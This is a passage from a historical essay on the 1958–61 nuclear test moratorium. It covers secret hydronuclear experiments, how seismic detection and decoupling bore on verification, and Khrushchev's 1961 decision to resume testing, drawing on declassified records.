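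The Los Alamos shots are hard to call a breach, because none released as much energy as half a pound of explosive and their main purpose was to prevent accidents. The secrecy is harder to defend. Officials kept an announcement ready, but almost nobody outside Los Alamos noticed the programme until George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, published his memoirs in 1976. If the Americans had been sure that other governments would agree with their definition, they could have published it. McCone expected the Soviet Union to use the news to claim that the United States had resumed testing.

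Thorn and Westervelt say no one discussed small, unobservable hydronuclear experiments when the moratorium began. That may be true of this method, but Wiesner had raised the wider problem of undetectable tests in August 1958. Officials had left it open, so the first definition came from the agency that wanted to do the experiments.

A government that could define a test in secret could also change the definition. According to a State Department list of documents, Kennedy approved raising the limit on laboratory experiments to one ton on 7 August 1961. Los Alamos never used the higher limit, because its largest experiment came before the change and the experiments ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing.

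| Date | Largest nuclear release allowed, in TNT | Who set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| December 1959 | 1 pound | Eisenhower |
| By summer 1961 | 10 pounds | US government |
| August 1961 | 1 ton | Kennedy |
| Late 1970s | 100 pounds | Carter administration, for a proposed treaty |
| 1996 | About 1 ton | Russian ministries, in counting past Soviet tests |

As late as 1987, Thorn and Westervelt wrote that nobody had officially defined a nuclear explosion. They suggested counting a fission release as one when it reached about one kilocalorie per gram, roughly what high explosive releases. The 1959 limit, equal to one pound of TNT, falls below that threshold, and Kennedy's 1961 limit, equal to one ton, falls above it. In a device with one kilogram of plutonium, for example, one pound comes to a little under half a kilocalorie per gram and one ton to about a thousand. An experiment near Kennedy's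 limit would therefore have been a small nuclear explosion by the laboratory's own later standard, and in effect a breach of the moratorium even if it was called laboratory work.

### Soviet experiments of the same kind

Soviet scientists used the same method. *Nuclear Testing at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin et al., 2005) reports 89 Soviet hydronuclear experiments before 1990, of which 72 were fired on the surface, 15 underground and two in the atmosphere. An official Russian history it quotes puts the total above 90 and says most released less energy than 100 kilograms of explosive. That limit is several hundred times the energy released by the largest Los Alamos shot, but it does not show how large a typical Soviet experiment was.

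These totals are undated, so they cannot show whether the Soviet Union did such work during the pause. *The Containment of Soviet Underground Nuclear Explosions* (Adushkin, 2001) mentions a list of the experiments in a 1998 Russian work by Andryushin and others, which could settle the question if it gives dates. For now, the accusation that both sides did the same is plausible but unproved.

The Russian rule for counting tests came long after the moratorium, but it shows how far two reasonable definitions can differ. According to *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, the Natural Resources Defense Council's list of Soviet tests, Russia leaves out experiments that release energy equivalent to about one ton of TNT or less, except for failed devices and safety tests. Read literally, this rule would count the American safety shots as nuclear tests but not a weapons experiment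 of the same size. The history that Khalturin and colleagues quote states the rule without these exceptions and says that it follows the American classification.

An agreed definition in 1958 would have forced each government to decide beforehand what it was giving up, and to ask the others before changing the definition, though it would not have let anyone detect a one-pound release from another continent. It might also have saved later negotiators some trouble. During the test ban talks under President Carter, American agencies argued at great length over which small experiments a treaty should allow. According to Thorn and Westervelt, most participants did not know about the experiments of 1960–61.

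### Protest or leave

The General Assembly served as a forum of sorts in November 1958. Delegates could condemn the Soviet Union within days because everyone agreed on the facts and the Soviet Union had defended its tests openly. The Assembly could do nothing about the hydronuclear experiments because it did not know of them. It also had no inspectors to examine suspicions of secret testing, such as the one that worried participants in the December 1959 meeting even though Allen Dulles said there was "no evidence whatsoever". The Geneva conference brought the right three governments together, but they were there to write a treaty, and compliance with the existing promises was not on the agenda.

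At the December meeting, George Allen, who ran the US Information Agency, suggested a simpler arrangement in which the parties would set up control posts without on-site inspection and publish any questionable event. He thought the publicity might deter cheating. The others did not agree. McCone and Gates were concerned with proof, which Allen's plan could not provide, but the plan would have let a government raise a doubt in public without first deciding to resume testing.

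Governments also had no agreed response between protesting and leaving the moratorium. After the two Soviet shots, Eisenhower could in principle have fired two of the shots left over from the Nevada series and then stopped again. Because no rule covered such a reply, other governments might well have taken it as the end of the pause. The Soviet claim to match Western tests was a kind of measured response, but the governments had not agreed on a date to count from. Moscow counted from 31 March, just after finishing its own spring series, and Washington had no reason to accept that date.

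Governments had no response to a suspected violation short of ending the pause, so they often found it easiest to do nothing. This helped the pause survive its first week, but it also let each government keep quiet about its suspicions and its own questionable experiments. On 28 August 1961, Western negotiators offered consultations and an expert panel, which would have partly solved the problem, but the Soviet Union announced two days later that it would resume testing.

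## Whether a secret test could have been detected

The control posts discussed at Geneva never went into service, so a government that suspected a secret test during the moratorium had to rely on its own instruments and spies. American instruments could detect most Soviet tests in the atmosphere. They could also record underground shocks, but could not show whether a bomb had caused them. Much of the confusion about secret testing came from officials who did not distinguish between detecting an event and identifying it.

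### Explosions in the air

The American detection network belonged to an air force office, AFOAT-1. Its technical director, Doyle Northrup, described it early in 1958 in an appendix to *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (Lay, 1958). Ten acoustic stations, two of them British, surrounded the Soviet Union. Each had four microphones at the corners of a square six to ten miles across, so the order in which a pressure wave reached them showed its direction. Bearings from several stations could locate an explosion to within about 100 miles. Radio receivers recorded the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, but they also recorded millions of lightning flashes, so analysts could identify the pulse only when they knew its approximate time from another instrument.

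Proof came from debris collected by aircraft. Crews based in Japan and Alaska flew every day through air that had crossed the Soviet Union and filtered it, and chemists used short-lived isotopes to date any debris. By then AFOAT-1 had identified 48 Soviet tests. Debris alone had revealed five of them, and the crews had found no debris from four others. Northrup estimated a 90 per cent or better chance of detecting a shot of ten kilotons or more over the Soviet Union or China below 50,000 feet, and about a 30 per cent chance at three kilotons.

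A moratorium made this work easier because, as old fallout cleared from the air, a smaller sample would be enough to show that an explosion was recent. Northrup worried more about the far south, where a shot of several hundred kilotons might go unnoticed. He also imagined a Soviet submarine setting off a device in the Marshall Islands, the American test area, so that the world would blame the United States.

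### Explosions underground

A well-buried test releases no debris or radio pulse, so only seismographs can detect it from a distance.

Explosions and earthquakes start differently. An explosion pushes the rock outward on all sides, so every station should first record a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing the ground in two of the four quarters around the fault and pulling it in the other two. If any station records a pull first, the event was almost certainly an earthquake.

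The method fails for small events because the first movement is often faint, and storms and human activity keep the ground trembling. Northrup doubted that distant stations could use it below about five kilotons. When this background hides the initial pull toward the source that indicates an earthquake, the record fits an explosion equally well. The other clues are weaker. A very deep shock must be natural, but most earthquakes are shallow. Earthquakes usually shake the ground from side to side, but some explosions do too.

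The site of an underground test also showed little evidence of the explosion. In another appendix to the memorandum, Harold Brown and Hans Bethe described the 1.7-kiloton Rainier shot of 1957, which took place 800 feet underground. It registered as magnitude 4.2, on a logarithmic scale where each whole step means ten times the ground motion. Most observers two and a half miles away felt nothing. Rocks rolled down the mesa, but nobody could tell them from rocks moved by earlier tremors, and no radioactivity reached the surface. The solid debris lay in a shell a few feet thick, about 55 feet from the centre. Seismographs would lead inspectors to within about five miles, and they would then have to find the hidden tunnel and drill into that shell.

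The Rainier test provided almost the only evidence on underground explosions that the Geneva experts had in the summer of 1958. Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a CIA account of the conference, recalled that the Soviet scientists tended to argue from theory and to make detection look easy. One of them, the Nobel laureate Nikolai Semenov, said that some Western data must be faulty because they conflicted with his theories. The Soviet side first proposed 100 control posts. The Western scientists wanted at least five stations to record a clear first movement from any shock, which required far more posts, and the Soviet scientists eventually conceded.

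Even that network would leave some shocks unexplained. The experts thought that unexplained shocks of five kilotons or more might prompt as many as 100 requests for inspection a year. They also relied on deterrence. Scoville wrote that a violator could never feel safe if inspectors visited the site of every unexplained shock of that size and a random sample of smaller ones.

### From five kilotons to twenty

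The underground shots of Hardtack II soon gave the Americans better data. Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, presented the results to senior officials on 30 December 1958, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The signals were only about 60 per cent as strong as the Rainier data had suggested. At distances over 2,000 kilometres, the first movement was also weaker relative to the rest of the signal than the experts had assumed. A group of seismologists concluded that the experts' statements about five kilotons should "apply more nearly to about 20 KT".

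James Fisk, the physicist who had led the Western experts, told the meeting that the network would still record nearly as many underground explosions as before, but that it had become worse at identifying them because more earthquakes would now look like possible bombs. This change has often been mistaken for a fourfold loss in the ability to detect tests. The difficulty of identification mattered for a treaty because any unexplained shock could prompt a visit by foreign inspectors, and the Soviet Union wanted very few visits.

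Officials considered several solutions. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to ban only tests in the atmosphere. Killian's committee suggested improving the network, for example by raising the number of seismographs at each post from ten to a hundred, which might make faint signals stand out about three times better. Others favoured a threshold below which underground tests would remain legal. James Wadsworth, the American negotiator, thought the Soviet delegation would be suspicious of the data at first but would probably accept them if approached properly. Soviet scientists did not accept the data, and the dispute lasted all year.

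### Muffling an explosion

Killian also set up a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner to look for ways to improve detection. The panel found some, but also worked out how a state might defeat them. Berkner sent Killian the analysis in March 1959 (*Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*).

An ordinary underground explosion crushes and melts the surrounding rock and pushes it outward, which produces most of the seismic signal. If the bomb explodes in the middle of a large cavity, the hot gas spreads its pressure over a much larger wall. If that pressure stays below the strength of the rock, the wall flexes and springs back without breaking, and the ground far away hardly moves. This effect is called decoupling. Once the cavity is large enough for this to happen, enlarging it does not weaken the signal further.

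The panel calculated that the signal could be about 700 times weaker than Rainier's. At that rate, a network that could just detect five kilotons would miss a muffled explosion of 3.5 megatons. The panel did not believe that anyone could build a cavity for such a bomb. It also acknowledged that it was "entirely ignorant" of how often rock contains cracks that would spoil the effect, and that it could not explain why its theory predicted a shock 30 times smaller than the one observed from open-air explosions. The firmest conclusion it would sign was that muffling could weaken the signal by a factor of ten or more. It had some evidence for this, since one Hardtack II shot that nobody had tried to muffle had produced a signal ten times weaker than another of about the same yield.

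The practical obstacle was digging a large enough cavity. The panel assumed that rock could stand a pressure of 50 atmospheres, which meant a cavity of 150,000 cubic metres for each kiloton. A 20-kiloton test would need three million cubic metres, or a sphere about 180 metres across. Digging it in a salt dome, the cheapest place to dig, would mean disposing of about 6.5 million tons of salt without attracting attention.

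Fisk led another panel on the subject for McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser. His 1961 report, *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 2*, put the full decoupling factor at 300 and was more specific about the cost. Cavities big enough to muffle three kilotons already existed. A salt cavity for 90 kilotons looked feasible, though nobody had dug one. A programme of 50-kiloton tests would cost roughly $7 million a shot if each cavity served for three shots. That was three to five times the normal cost, but a superpower could afford it. Preparation would take two to five years, so a country cheating on the moratorium might barely have been ready to test when it ended, even if it had started digging when it began.

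### A threshold at magnitude 4.75

Scientists from both sides began meeting in Geneva on 25 November 1959 to re-examine the data, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They failed to agree on criteria for identifying explosions, and each delegation interpreted the same records in the way that suited its government. Harold Brown reported to McCone that foolproof detection was impossible and that the United States should resume testing, according to the summary in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

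Brown was right about foolproof detection, but his advice does not follow from it, because nobody needed to catch every test. The Bethe group, of which Brown was a member, had made this point in the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Transmittal of Report* (1958). The group wrote that it was enough if the risk of exposure was too great for the Soviet Union to accept, and that this risk would grow quickly if the country needed several tests. A single test would have gained the Soviet Union very little. If each secret test had a one-in-five chance of being exposed, one test would probably stay secret, but a series of ten would have about a nine-in-ten chance of exposure.

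In February 1960 the Americans chose instead to leave underground tests below magnitude 4.75 out of the ban. They defined the threshold by magnitude because that is what seismographs measure. Fisk's panel later equated the threshold with a 20-kiloton explosion in rock like that at the Rainier test site. The British, who wanted a complete ban, objected to the exemption.

In 1958 Wadsworth had predicted that Soviet propagandists would call any threshold proof that the Americans had never wanted to stop testing, but the Soviet government accepted this one on condition of a moratorium on smaller tests. Inspections would cover large explosions, while small ones would be limited only by another promise that nobody could check. Fisk's panel thought that partial decoupling would allow tests of up to 150 kilotons under the threshold, so without the moratorium those tests would have been legal.

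The two governments never agreed on the number of inspections, and the Fisk panel's figures help explain why the number mattered. The panel estimated how many shocks in the Soviet Union would remain unexplained each year, first with the control posts evenly spaced, as agreed in 1958, and then with most of them moved into earthquake zones such as Kamchatka.

| Unexplained shocks a year in the Soviet Union | Posts on the 1958 grid | Posts moved to earthquake zones |
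|---|---|---|
| Above magnitude 4.75, two years after the start | 70–75 | 56–62 |
| Above magnitude 4.75, four years after the start | 53–70 | 14–20 |
| Above magnitude 4.35 (about 5 kilotons), four years after the start | 170–190 | 46–60 |

The panel warned that all these numbers could be wrong by a factor of two, but moving the posts would still have helped detection more than most of the bargaining. With the improved layout, the 12 to 20 visits the West wanted would have covered most of the unexplained shocks above the threshold in an average year. The three the Soviet Union offered would have covered about one in six. A violator might still have hesitated at those odds, especially before testing more than once.

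### A worked example

Seismologists later had many Soviet explosions to measure. For tests in hard rock at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, a standard formula is

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

A one-kiloton explosion has a calculated seismic magnitude of 4.45, and a 20-kiloton explosion has one of 5.43. Decoupling, which means muffling the explosion by firing it in a large cavity, lowers the magnitude by 1 if it weakens the signal by a factor of ten, by 1.85 for a factor of 70, and by 2.48 for a factor of 300. The factor of 70 comes from the only direct American nuclear test of decoupling, in 1966, when a crew in Mississippi fired a 0.38-kiloton device in a salt cavity left by an earlier explosion. The signal was about 70 times weaker than normal.

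| Explosion | 1 kiloton | 20 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Rock like Rainier's, on the scale of 1960 | about 3.9 | 4.75 |
| Hard rock | 4.45 | 5.43 |
| Hard rock, muffled by a factor of 10 | 3.45 | 4.43 |
| Hard rock, muffled by a factor of 70 | 2.60 | 3.58 |
| Hard rock, muffled by a factor of 300 | 1.97 | 2.95 |

The top row uses the Fisk panel's two reference points, magnitude 4.35 for five kilotons and 4.75 for twenty, and extends the line through them down to one kiloton.

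In hard rock at Semipalatinsk, an explosion needed only about 2.5 kilotons to reach magnitude 4.75, one-eighth of what the Americans assumed. Nevada's softer rock weakens the signal at the source, and the hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of it on the way out. The Americans had calibrated their scale at home and applied it to the Soviet Union. The threshold they proposed would have bound the Soviet Union much more tightly than the United States, which neither side seems to have realised. Some American officials made a related mistake in the 1980s, when they accused the Soviet Union of exceeding a 150-kiloton limit, partly because they had read its signals on a Nevada scale.

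The Fisk panel judged in 1961 that the American network had a good chance of recording underground shots in the Soviet Union above five to ten kilotons, which corresponds to magnitudes of about 4.35 to 4.55 on the panel's scale. A shot of around one kiloton in hard rock would have produced a magnitude in that range. The network was thus better than the Americans thought, though the comparison is rough because seismologists have changed how they measure magnitude since then. A careful cheat would also have avoided hard rock because, as Brown and Bethe had noted, loose ground can muffle a small explosion at no extra cost.

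The scientists of 1959 overestimated the effect of decoupling, but they were right that it mattered. A factor of 70 is a tenth of the original theoretical figure, yet a decoupled 20-kiloton test, at magnitude 3.58, would still have escaped every network proposed at the time except a dense grid of unmanned stations.

### What Washington knew in 1961

Instruments could not settle whether the Soviet Union had tested in secret, so analysts had to judge Soviet motives. In April 1961 they estimated that fear of exposure had probably kept the Soviet Union from testing. The CIA later gave the title of their paper as *Possibility of Soviet Nuclear Testing During the Moratorium*.

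The judgment dated back to 1957, when analysts predicted that if the Soviet Union badly needed to test and the risk of detection was reasonably high, it would probably denounce a moratorium openly and make false accusations against the West to cover itself. The CIA repeated this in 1958 in a passage that Northrup included in his appendix. Both forecasts assumed a real risk of detection, and the second also assumed an inspection system, which did not exist in 1961.

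The Fisk panel had told McCloy in March that the Soviet Union could have tested secretly but that intelligence "does not support the thesis" that it had. In July Wolfgang Panofsky's panel began the summary of its report to Kennedy with the words "We do not know". The panel had seen some suspicious activity, but other technical work could explain it equally well. It thought that the Soviet Union could carry out a limited number of tests in the kiloton range with little chance of discovery. The Soviet Union could also attempt larger tests, even in the megaton class, but the cost, delay and risk of exposure would all rise with the yield. Since the panel saw no urgent need for an American test, it told Kennedy that he could decide whether to resume testing mainly on other grounds.

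The two panels had much the same evidence, and Panofsky's endorsed nearly all of the earlier technical findings, but the question had changed. McCloy was preparing to negotiate a treaty, while Kennedy had to decide whether to test. For Kennedy's decision, "we do not know" could support either side. Brown, by now at the Pentagon, used it to argue for assuming the worst, while others could point out that nearly three years of monitoring had found nothing. Neither inference is strong, because a network that was poor at identifying small underground tests would have found nothing whether or not there had been secret tests. The absence of any other sign, such as reports from defectors, should count slightly against secret testing.

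According to a footnote to Brown's letter replying to the panel, Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, wrote on 3 August that the panel's conclusion was consistent with the April estimate and that he had nothing important to add.

### The meeting of 8 August

Five days later Panofsky presented his findings to the National Security Council. According to the State Department's record, he stressed that a party determined to conceal could always succeed with enough effort. General Lyman Lemnitzer, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said their main concern was the lack of intelligence about the Soviet Union's activities, weapons and stockpile. Dulles objected strongly, saying his agencies knew much more than Lemnitzer supposed about the quality and content of the Soviet stockpile.

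Dulles and Lemnitzer were partly talking about different periods. Dulles could defend what he knew about weapons the Soviet Union had tested before November 1958, because filters and microphones had picked up those explosions. Lemnitzer was also asking about the period since then, for which the April estimate relied mainly on a view of Soviet motives.

In a briefing note that morning, McGeorge Bundy had suggested that the president ask Dulles a better question, whether intelligence could identify a really large secret programme. Bundy wrote that secret testing "is not an absolute matter", because different amounts of it carried different risks of discovery. By the panel's estimate of how long the Soviet Union would need to pull ahead, only a large programme posed the danger that the Pentagon feared. The published record contains no answer from Dulles.

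John McCloy, just back from talks with Khrushchev, reported that in a discussion of chemical explosions Khrushchev had said it all depended on what one meant by testing. Kennedy ended the discussion by asking General Maxwell Taylor, his military adviser, to find out exactly where Lemnitzer, Dulles and Panofsky disagreed. Bundy repeated the request in writing on 15 August. If the disagreements turned out to be basic, Kennedy wanted each side's position within two weeks, by 29 August. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August that it would test.

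The announcement did not settle whether the Soviets had already tested in secret. In their September estimate, the intelligence agencies still considered earlier secret tests possible, and noted that if there had been any, some of the new Soviet explosions would be meant to exploit the results.

### What came out later

The list of Soviet tests that Russian ministries published in 1996 includes none during the pause. It dates the first Soviet underground nuclear test to 11 October 1961, six weeks after the moratorium ended. If the list is right, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was concealing a kind of test it had not yet carried out.

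The list comes from the Russian government and omits the smallest experiments, but a programme large enough to change the military balance would be much harder to hide. It would have involved thousands of people and left cavities or contaminated tunnels, and no account of one has emerged since Soviet weapons scientists began publishing their histories. The analysts of April 1961 and the forecast of 1957 both seem to have been right. The Soviet Union left the moratorium openly while making accusations against the West, although it could probably have carried out a few small underground tests undetected.

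### Detection now

Fisk's panel had hoped that long seismic waves, which travel along the earth's surface, might help to identify explosions, and they did. An earthquake usually produces much stronger surface waves than an explosion whose first waves are equally strong. By the 1970s seismologists could use this difference to tell earthquakes from explosions for most moderate-sized events. For smaller events, they later compared high-frequency waves at stations closer to the source, since explosions produce relatively little sideways shaking at those frequencies.

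The network built for the 1996 test ban treaty has roughly 300 working stations. In October 2006, stations around the world recorded North Korea's first test, an explosion of less than a kiloton, at about magnitude 4.1. A station in Canada later picked up radioactive xenon that had leaked from the site. The network can now reliably record events of about magnitude 3.5 in much of Eurasia. By the hard-rock formula, that corresponds to an ordinary explosion of about 50 tons, whereas the experts of 1958 had hoped to identify explosions of five kilotons.

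The last rows of the earlier table show today's detection limit. A 20-kiloton test muffled by a factor of 70 would register at about magnitude 3.6, so the network should record it, and satellites might see the excavation. A one-kiloton test muffled to the same degree would register at about 2.6. The worldwide network would probably miss it, but a station close to the site might detect it. Signals this faint are hard to interpret even when a station records them, which is why the American accusation about the Chinese site at Lop Nur in 2020 has been so difficult to prove or dismiss.

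## When and why the Soviet Union decided to resume

If the Russian list of tests is complete, the Soviet Union kept the pause until 1 September 1961 and gave about a day's public warning before resuming tests. Its leaders had decided to resume well before that. Soviet minutes of three conversations Khrushchev held that summer, made public in 2025, make it possible to compare what he told foreigners with what he had already told his own scientists.

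### From Vienna to the first test

Khrushchev and Kennedy met in Vienna on 3 and 4 June 1961. According to the Wilson Center's Soviet minutes of a later conversation, Khrushchev recalled that Kennedy had mentioned in Vienna that American scientists wanted to test, and that he himself had replied, "we will follow you". At a Moscow rally on 21 June, pictured in Wellerstein's *An unearthly spectacle* (2021), Khrushchev repeated the warning and added that East Germany would have its peace treaty by the end of the year.

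On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev summoned weapon designers to the Kremlin, including the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped invent the Soviet hydrogen bomb and had since calculated how many people fallout would kill. According to sakharov.space's biographical page *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb*, Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union must soon resume testing and did not invite discussion. Sakharov handed him a note anyway, arguing that breaking the pause was against Soviet interests because the United States would use the opportunity to improve its weapons. He also asked whether new tests would do irreparable harm to the test ban talks and to disarmament.

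That same month, the Panofsky panel told Kennedy that if both countries tested, the Soviet Union would soon catch up with the United States. Each government had scientists who thought testing would mainly help the other side.

Khrushchev waited until dinner and then answered Sakharov for half an hour or more, growing redder and louder. He said that the Soviet Union could not allow itself fewer tests than the United States, and that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. Soviet policy, he said, had to be conducted from a position of strength, even if the government did not advertise this.

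According to the American Institute of Physics page *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Sakharov was the only person who objected openly. He then obeyed and took charge of the largest bomb in the series. Somebody at the meeting, possibly his colleague Yuri Trutnev, had proposed a 100-megaton device, and Khrushchev had seized on the idea. Wellerstein reports that Sakharov hoped the designers would learn so much from this series that it would be the last in the atmosphere.

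On 26 July, sixteen days after the Kremlin meeting, Khrushchev received John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser. McCloy was looking for a way for each country to convince the other that it would not test. He suggested a gentlemen's agreement against atmospheric tests and said he did not expect countries to resume them. Khrushchev replied that Soviet designers had accumulated many inventions and were pressing him hard to test them. He said the pressure had grown with the Berlin crisis and that Western threats of war helped those applying it. He said he had resisted so far and that whether to test was "a question of the future".

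Earlier in the conversation he had mentioned that his scientists had proposed a 100-megaton bomb and needed explosions to develop it. He had told them that the Americans might test first "and thereby help us".

East Germany began to close the border around West Berlin on 13 August. At a secret Kremlin briefing that month, officers carried in a wooden model of the big bomb, and a colonel remembered Khrushchev stroking it for a long time. The Soviet Union broadcast its announcement at 7 p.m. Washington time on 30 August (31 August in Moscow). The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that the US government knew of it in advance through intelligence channels, though probably not long in advance, since officials were still telephoning one another about a reply that evening. On 1 September the Soviet Union exploded a device in the atmosphere at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The White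 House described it as substantially larger than the Hiroshima bomb, according to Realtime1960s' *Soviets Resume Testing of Nuclear Weapons*.

### Two explanations to Nehru

Nehru, who had called for a standstill on testing in 1954, arrived in Moscow a few days later. He and Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah, brought a letter from 25 leaders of non-aligned countries who had just met in Belgrade. University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961), the Soviet minutes of the conversation on 6 September, has a handwritten note that Khrushchev had not reviewed it, so he had not edited his own words.

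Khrushchev told Nehru that he had no choice. He said the Soviet Union had proposed a peace treaty with Germany, the West had answered with threats of war, and he could either capitulate or show his strength. He admitted that the tests made things harder for Kennedy, whose opponents would now call any compromise a surrender to intimidation. Nehru said the decision was a blow to a world that, partly because of Khrushchev's own efforts, thought testing was over. He expected the United States to follow, and feared that each step would make the next crisis harder to settle calmly. Neither man seems to have known that Kennedy had just ordered underground tests.

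The next day, according to the *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (University of Maryland Digital Archive, 1961), Khrushchev offered to explain the reasoning behind the decision and gave a rather different account. He said that France had kept testing and world opinion had let it. He called the Western system of control espionage and said he could not accept it. A test ban, he said, would work like a sleeping pill, because the public would relax while governments went on making bombs. Other countries would build their own, and he would have no convincing answer when they asked why they should not. "This is what we were guided by", he said. He mentioned Berlin only afterwards, when he cited the American mobilisation as one of the results of suspending tests.

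Khrushchev also misdescribed the coming tests on both days. On 6 September he promised several bombs of several dozen megatons, and on 7 September he said the biggest would be 20 megatons. Less than eight weeks later the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb. His explanations to Nehru are therefore better evidence of what he thought would persuade a sympathetic neutral leader than of why he decided to resume testing in July.

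### What American analysts concluded

On 7 September, while Khrushchev was giving Nehru his second explanation, the American intelligence agencies approved a joint paper on the same question. The CIA's estimate, numbered SNIE 11-11-61, explained the decision in four steps:

1. The Soviet Union had growing technical reasons to test. It wanted warheads for missile defence, bombs of very high yield, light bombs of low yield, and designs that used less uranium and plutonium. Missile defence was probably the most urgent.
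2. From early spring it showed little interest in a treaty, probably because its leaders expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. By July or August they could see that this was not about to happen.
3. Western firmness over Berlin then added a political reason. Moscow had tried an air show, a halt to troop reductions and a larger defence budget, and none of them had moved the West.
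4. The leaders decided, "probably in late July", to go ahead at test sites that crews had been preparing as a contingency for many months.

The Soviet minutes support the first two steps. Khrushchev told Nehru that the three tests so far had been of small anti-missile and anti-aircraft weapons. He liked to boast about missile defence, but he had no obvious reason to make this up. When he spoke to McCloy about the Americans helping him, he came close to admitting that he had been waiting for them to test.

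The wait was defensible. According to notes in the ICAAD archive, American atomic energy officials were discussing in June whether the United States should be ready to test before disarmament talks opened at the end of July. Seaborg thought being ready by then would be extremely difficult.

The third step has the order wrong. Khrushchev announced the larger budget and the halt to troop cuts on 8 July, the air show took place on 9 July, and he spoke to the designers on 10 July. He cannot have waited to see whether the milder measures worked, and he seems to have adopted all the measures together.

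The estimate also suggested reasons for announcing the resumption on 30 August. The Belgrade conference was about to open and would probably have condemned any resumption, and the United Nations was likely to take up testing in the autumn. New Western proposals at Geneva might also have hurried Moscow. The timing may have a simpler explanation. According to Veselovsky (2011), in *Tsar-Bomb Is 50*, a July government decree required the tests to begin by 1 September. He worked in the testing department of Arzamas-16, the laboratory where Sakharov designed bombs. If he is right, the announcement had to come at about the time it did, whatever the West proposed on 28 August. But he was writing fifty years later and may have been thinking of the date testing actually began.

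The Office of the Historian's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), the summary sent to McNamara, kept most of this but omitted a judgement that might have calmed its readers, namely that new designs could hardly become weapons within months.

### When they decided, and when they began to prepare

A government can prepare to test without having decided to, and the Soviet Union had done so before. In 1956 its designers built a bomb of perhaps 20 to 30 megatons and had it ready to test that autumn. Officials postponed the test because they could not predict the blast and fallout, and in 1958 they had the bomb dismantled.

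Khrushchev told the designers on 10 July 1961 that testing would resume, and Veselovsky puts the formal decree in the same month. American analysts guessed that the decision came in late July, which was about two weeks too late unless they were right about the date of the decree. Khrushchev could still have called the tests off at any time before the broadcast, so what he told McCloy about the future was not strictly false. But sixteen days after telling the designers that they would test, he also told McCloy that he had so far held out against them. That misled the official responsible for finding out whether an agreement was still possible.

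Preparation started earlier, but nobody outside the Russian archives can say when. The evidence is of several kinds:

- **Design work.** It never stopped. Victor Adamski, one of Sakharov's colleagues, recalled that they worked out the scheme for a giant bomb after reading foreign press reports about such weapons in May 1960.
- **Assignments.** Veselovsky says the theorists at Arzamas-16 already had their own devices to develop before the July decision.
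- **Test sites.** The American estimate says that contingency work had gone on for many months.
- **Lead times.** In 1958 Khrushchev said a new series took a year to prepare, and John Foster gave a similar figure for an American one in 1961. Counting back a year from 1 September gives the autumn of 1960. On 12 October 1960, as Menzies (1961), in *Statement by the Prime Minister*, recalled, Khrushchev told him that the suspension of tests was of diminishing importance.

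The argument from lead times is the weakest, since crews who had stayed ready throughout the pause would not have needed a year to prepare. A quick first shot is also weak evidence of long preparation. The United States exploded a small device underground on 15 September, ten days after Kennedy's order, although Bundy had asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a standby plan only on 8 August, according to the Office of the Historian's *August 1961*. Only a long series, such as the one the Soviet Union carried out that autumn, needs many devices and crews at the start.

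The largest bomb of that series was clearly not ready in July. The designers reused a casing from the abandoned project of 1956, after a delegation found six of them in another laboratory's warehouses. The only aircraft that could carry the bomb was awaiting disposal and needed new engines. Mathematicians borrowed computers in Moscow at night and at weekends, builders extended the assembly shop in two weeks, and the team finished its report on the design six days before the test. This haste suggests that the government had not planned the whole series in advance. The laboratories probably had a stock of ordinary designs waiting and added the giant one when Khrushchev asked for ideas.

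### Whether preparing broke a promise

In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume tests unless the Western powers did. Nuclear Weapon Archive dates a similar pledge by Khrushchev to 3 January 1960. Neither promise barred preparations or required advance notice, which only the United States had promised to give. On 15 September 1961, according to Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*, Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had resumed "without warning but after a great deal of preparation".

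Washington was also about to prepare for tests. At the end of July, *Memorandum by the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs* (Bundy, 1961) set out a plan under which Kennedy might authorise standby preparations "as quiet as possible", for tests no earlier than 1962. If the preparations leaked, officials would describe them as only a precaution. Khrushchev ordered tests for the autumn within about three weeks of this plan. Neither government regarded preparation as a breach. The Soviet Union broke its pledge when it tested on 1 September, unless the French tests had already released it from that pledge.

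Outsiders could see some of the Soviet activity but could not interpret it. McCloy told Khrushchev that the Americans knew of large explosions in the Soviet Union but did not know whether they were nuclear. The Panofsky panel had the same trouble with suspicious activity at possible test sites. The Soviet sites had permanent garrisons, and in a closed country a few more technicians and instruments at a military base looked routine.

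McCloy also considered inviting the Soviet government to inspect the American test ranges, but he saw that it would not help much. He remarked that Khrushchev might say the Americans had begun preparing the day after the visitors left. Observers who stayed at the sites would have been harder to evade, and with a declared list of permitted work they would have known what to look for, but neither government proposed this in 1961.

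Khrushchev also hinted that he might resume testing. He told McCloy that defending his country mattered more to him than public opinion, which might condemn new tests. Together with the end of Soviet interest in the Geneva talks, this was a fairly plain warning. But for two years he had been making conditional threats to test, so listeners had reason to discount this one.

### Weighing the causes

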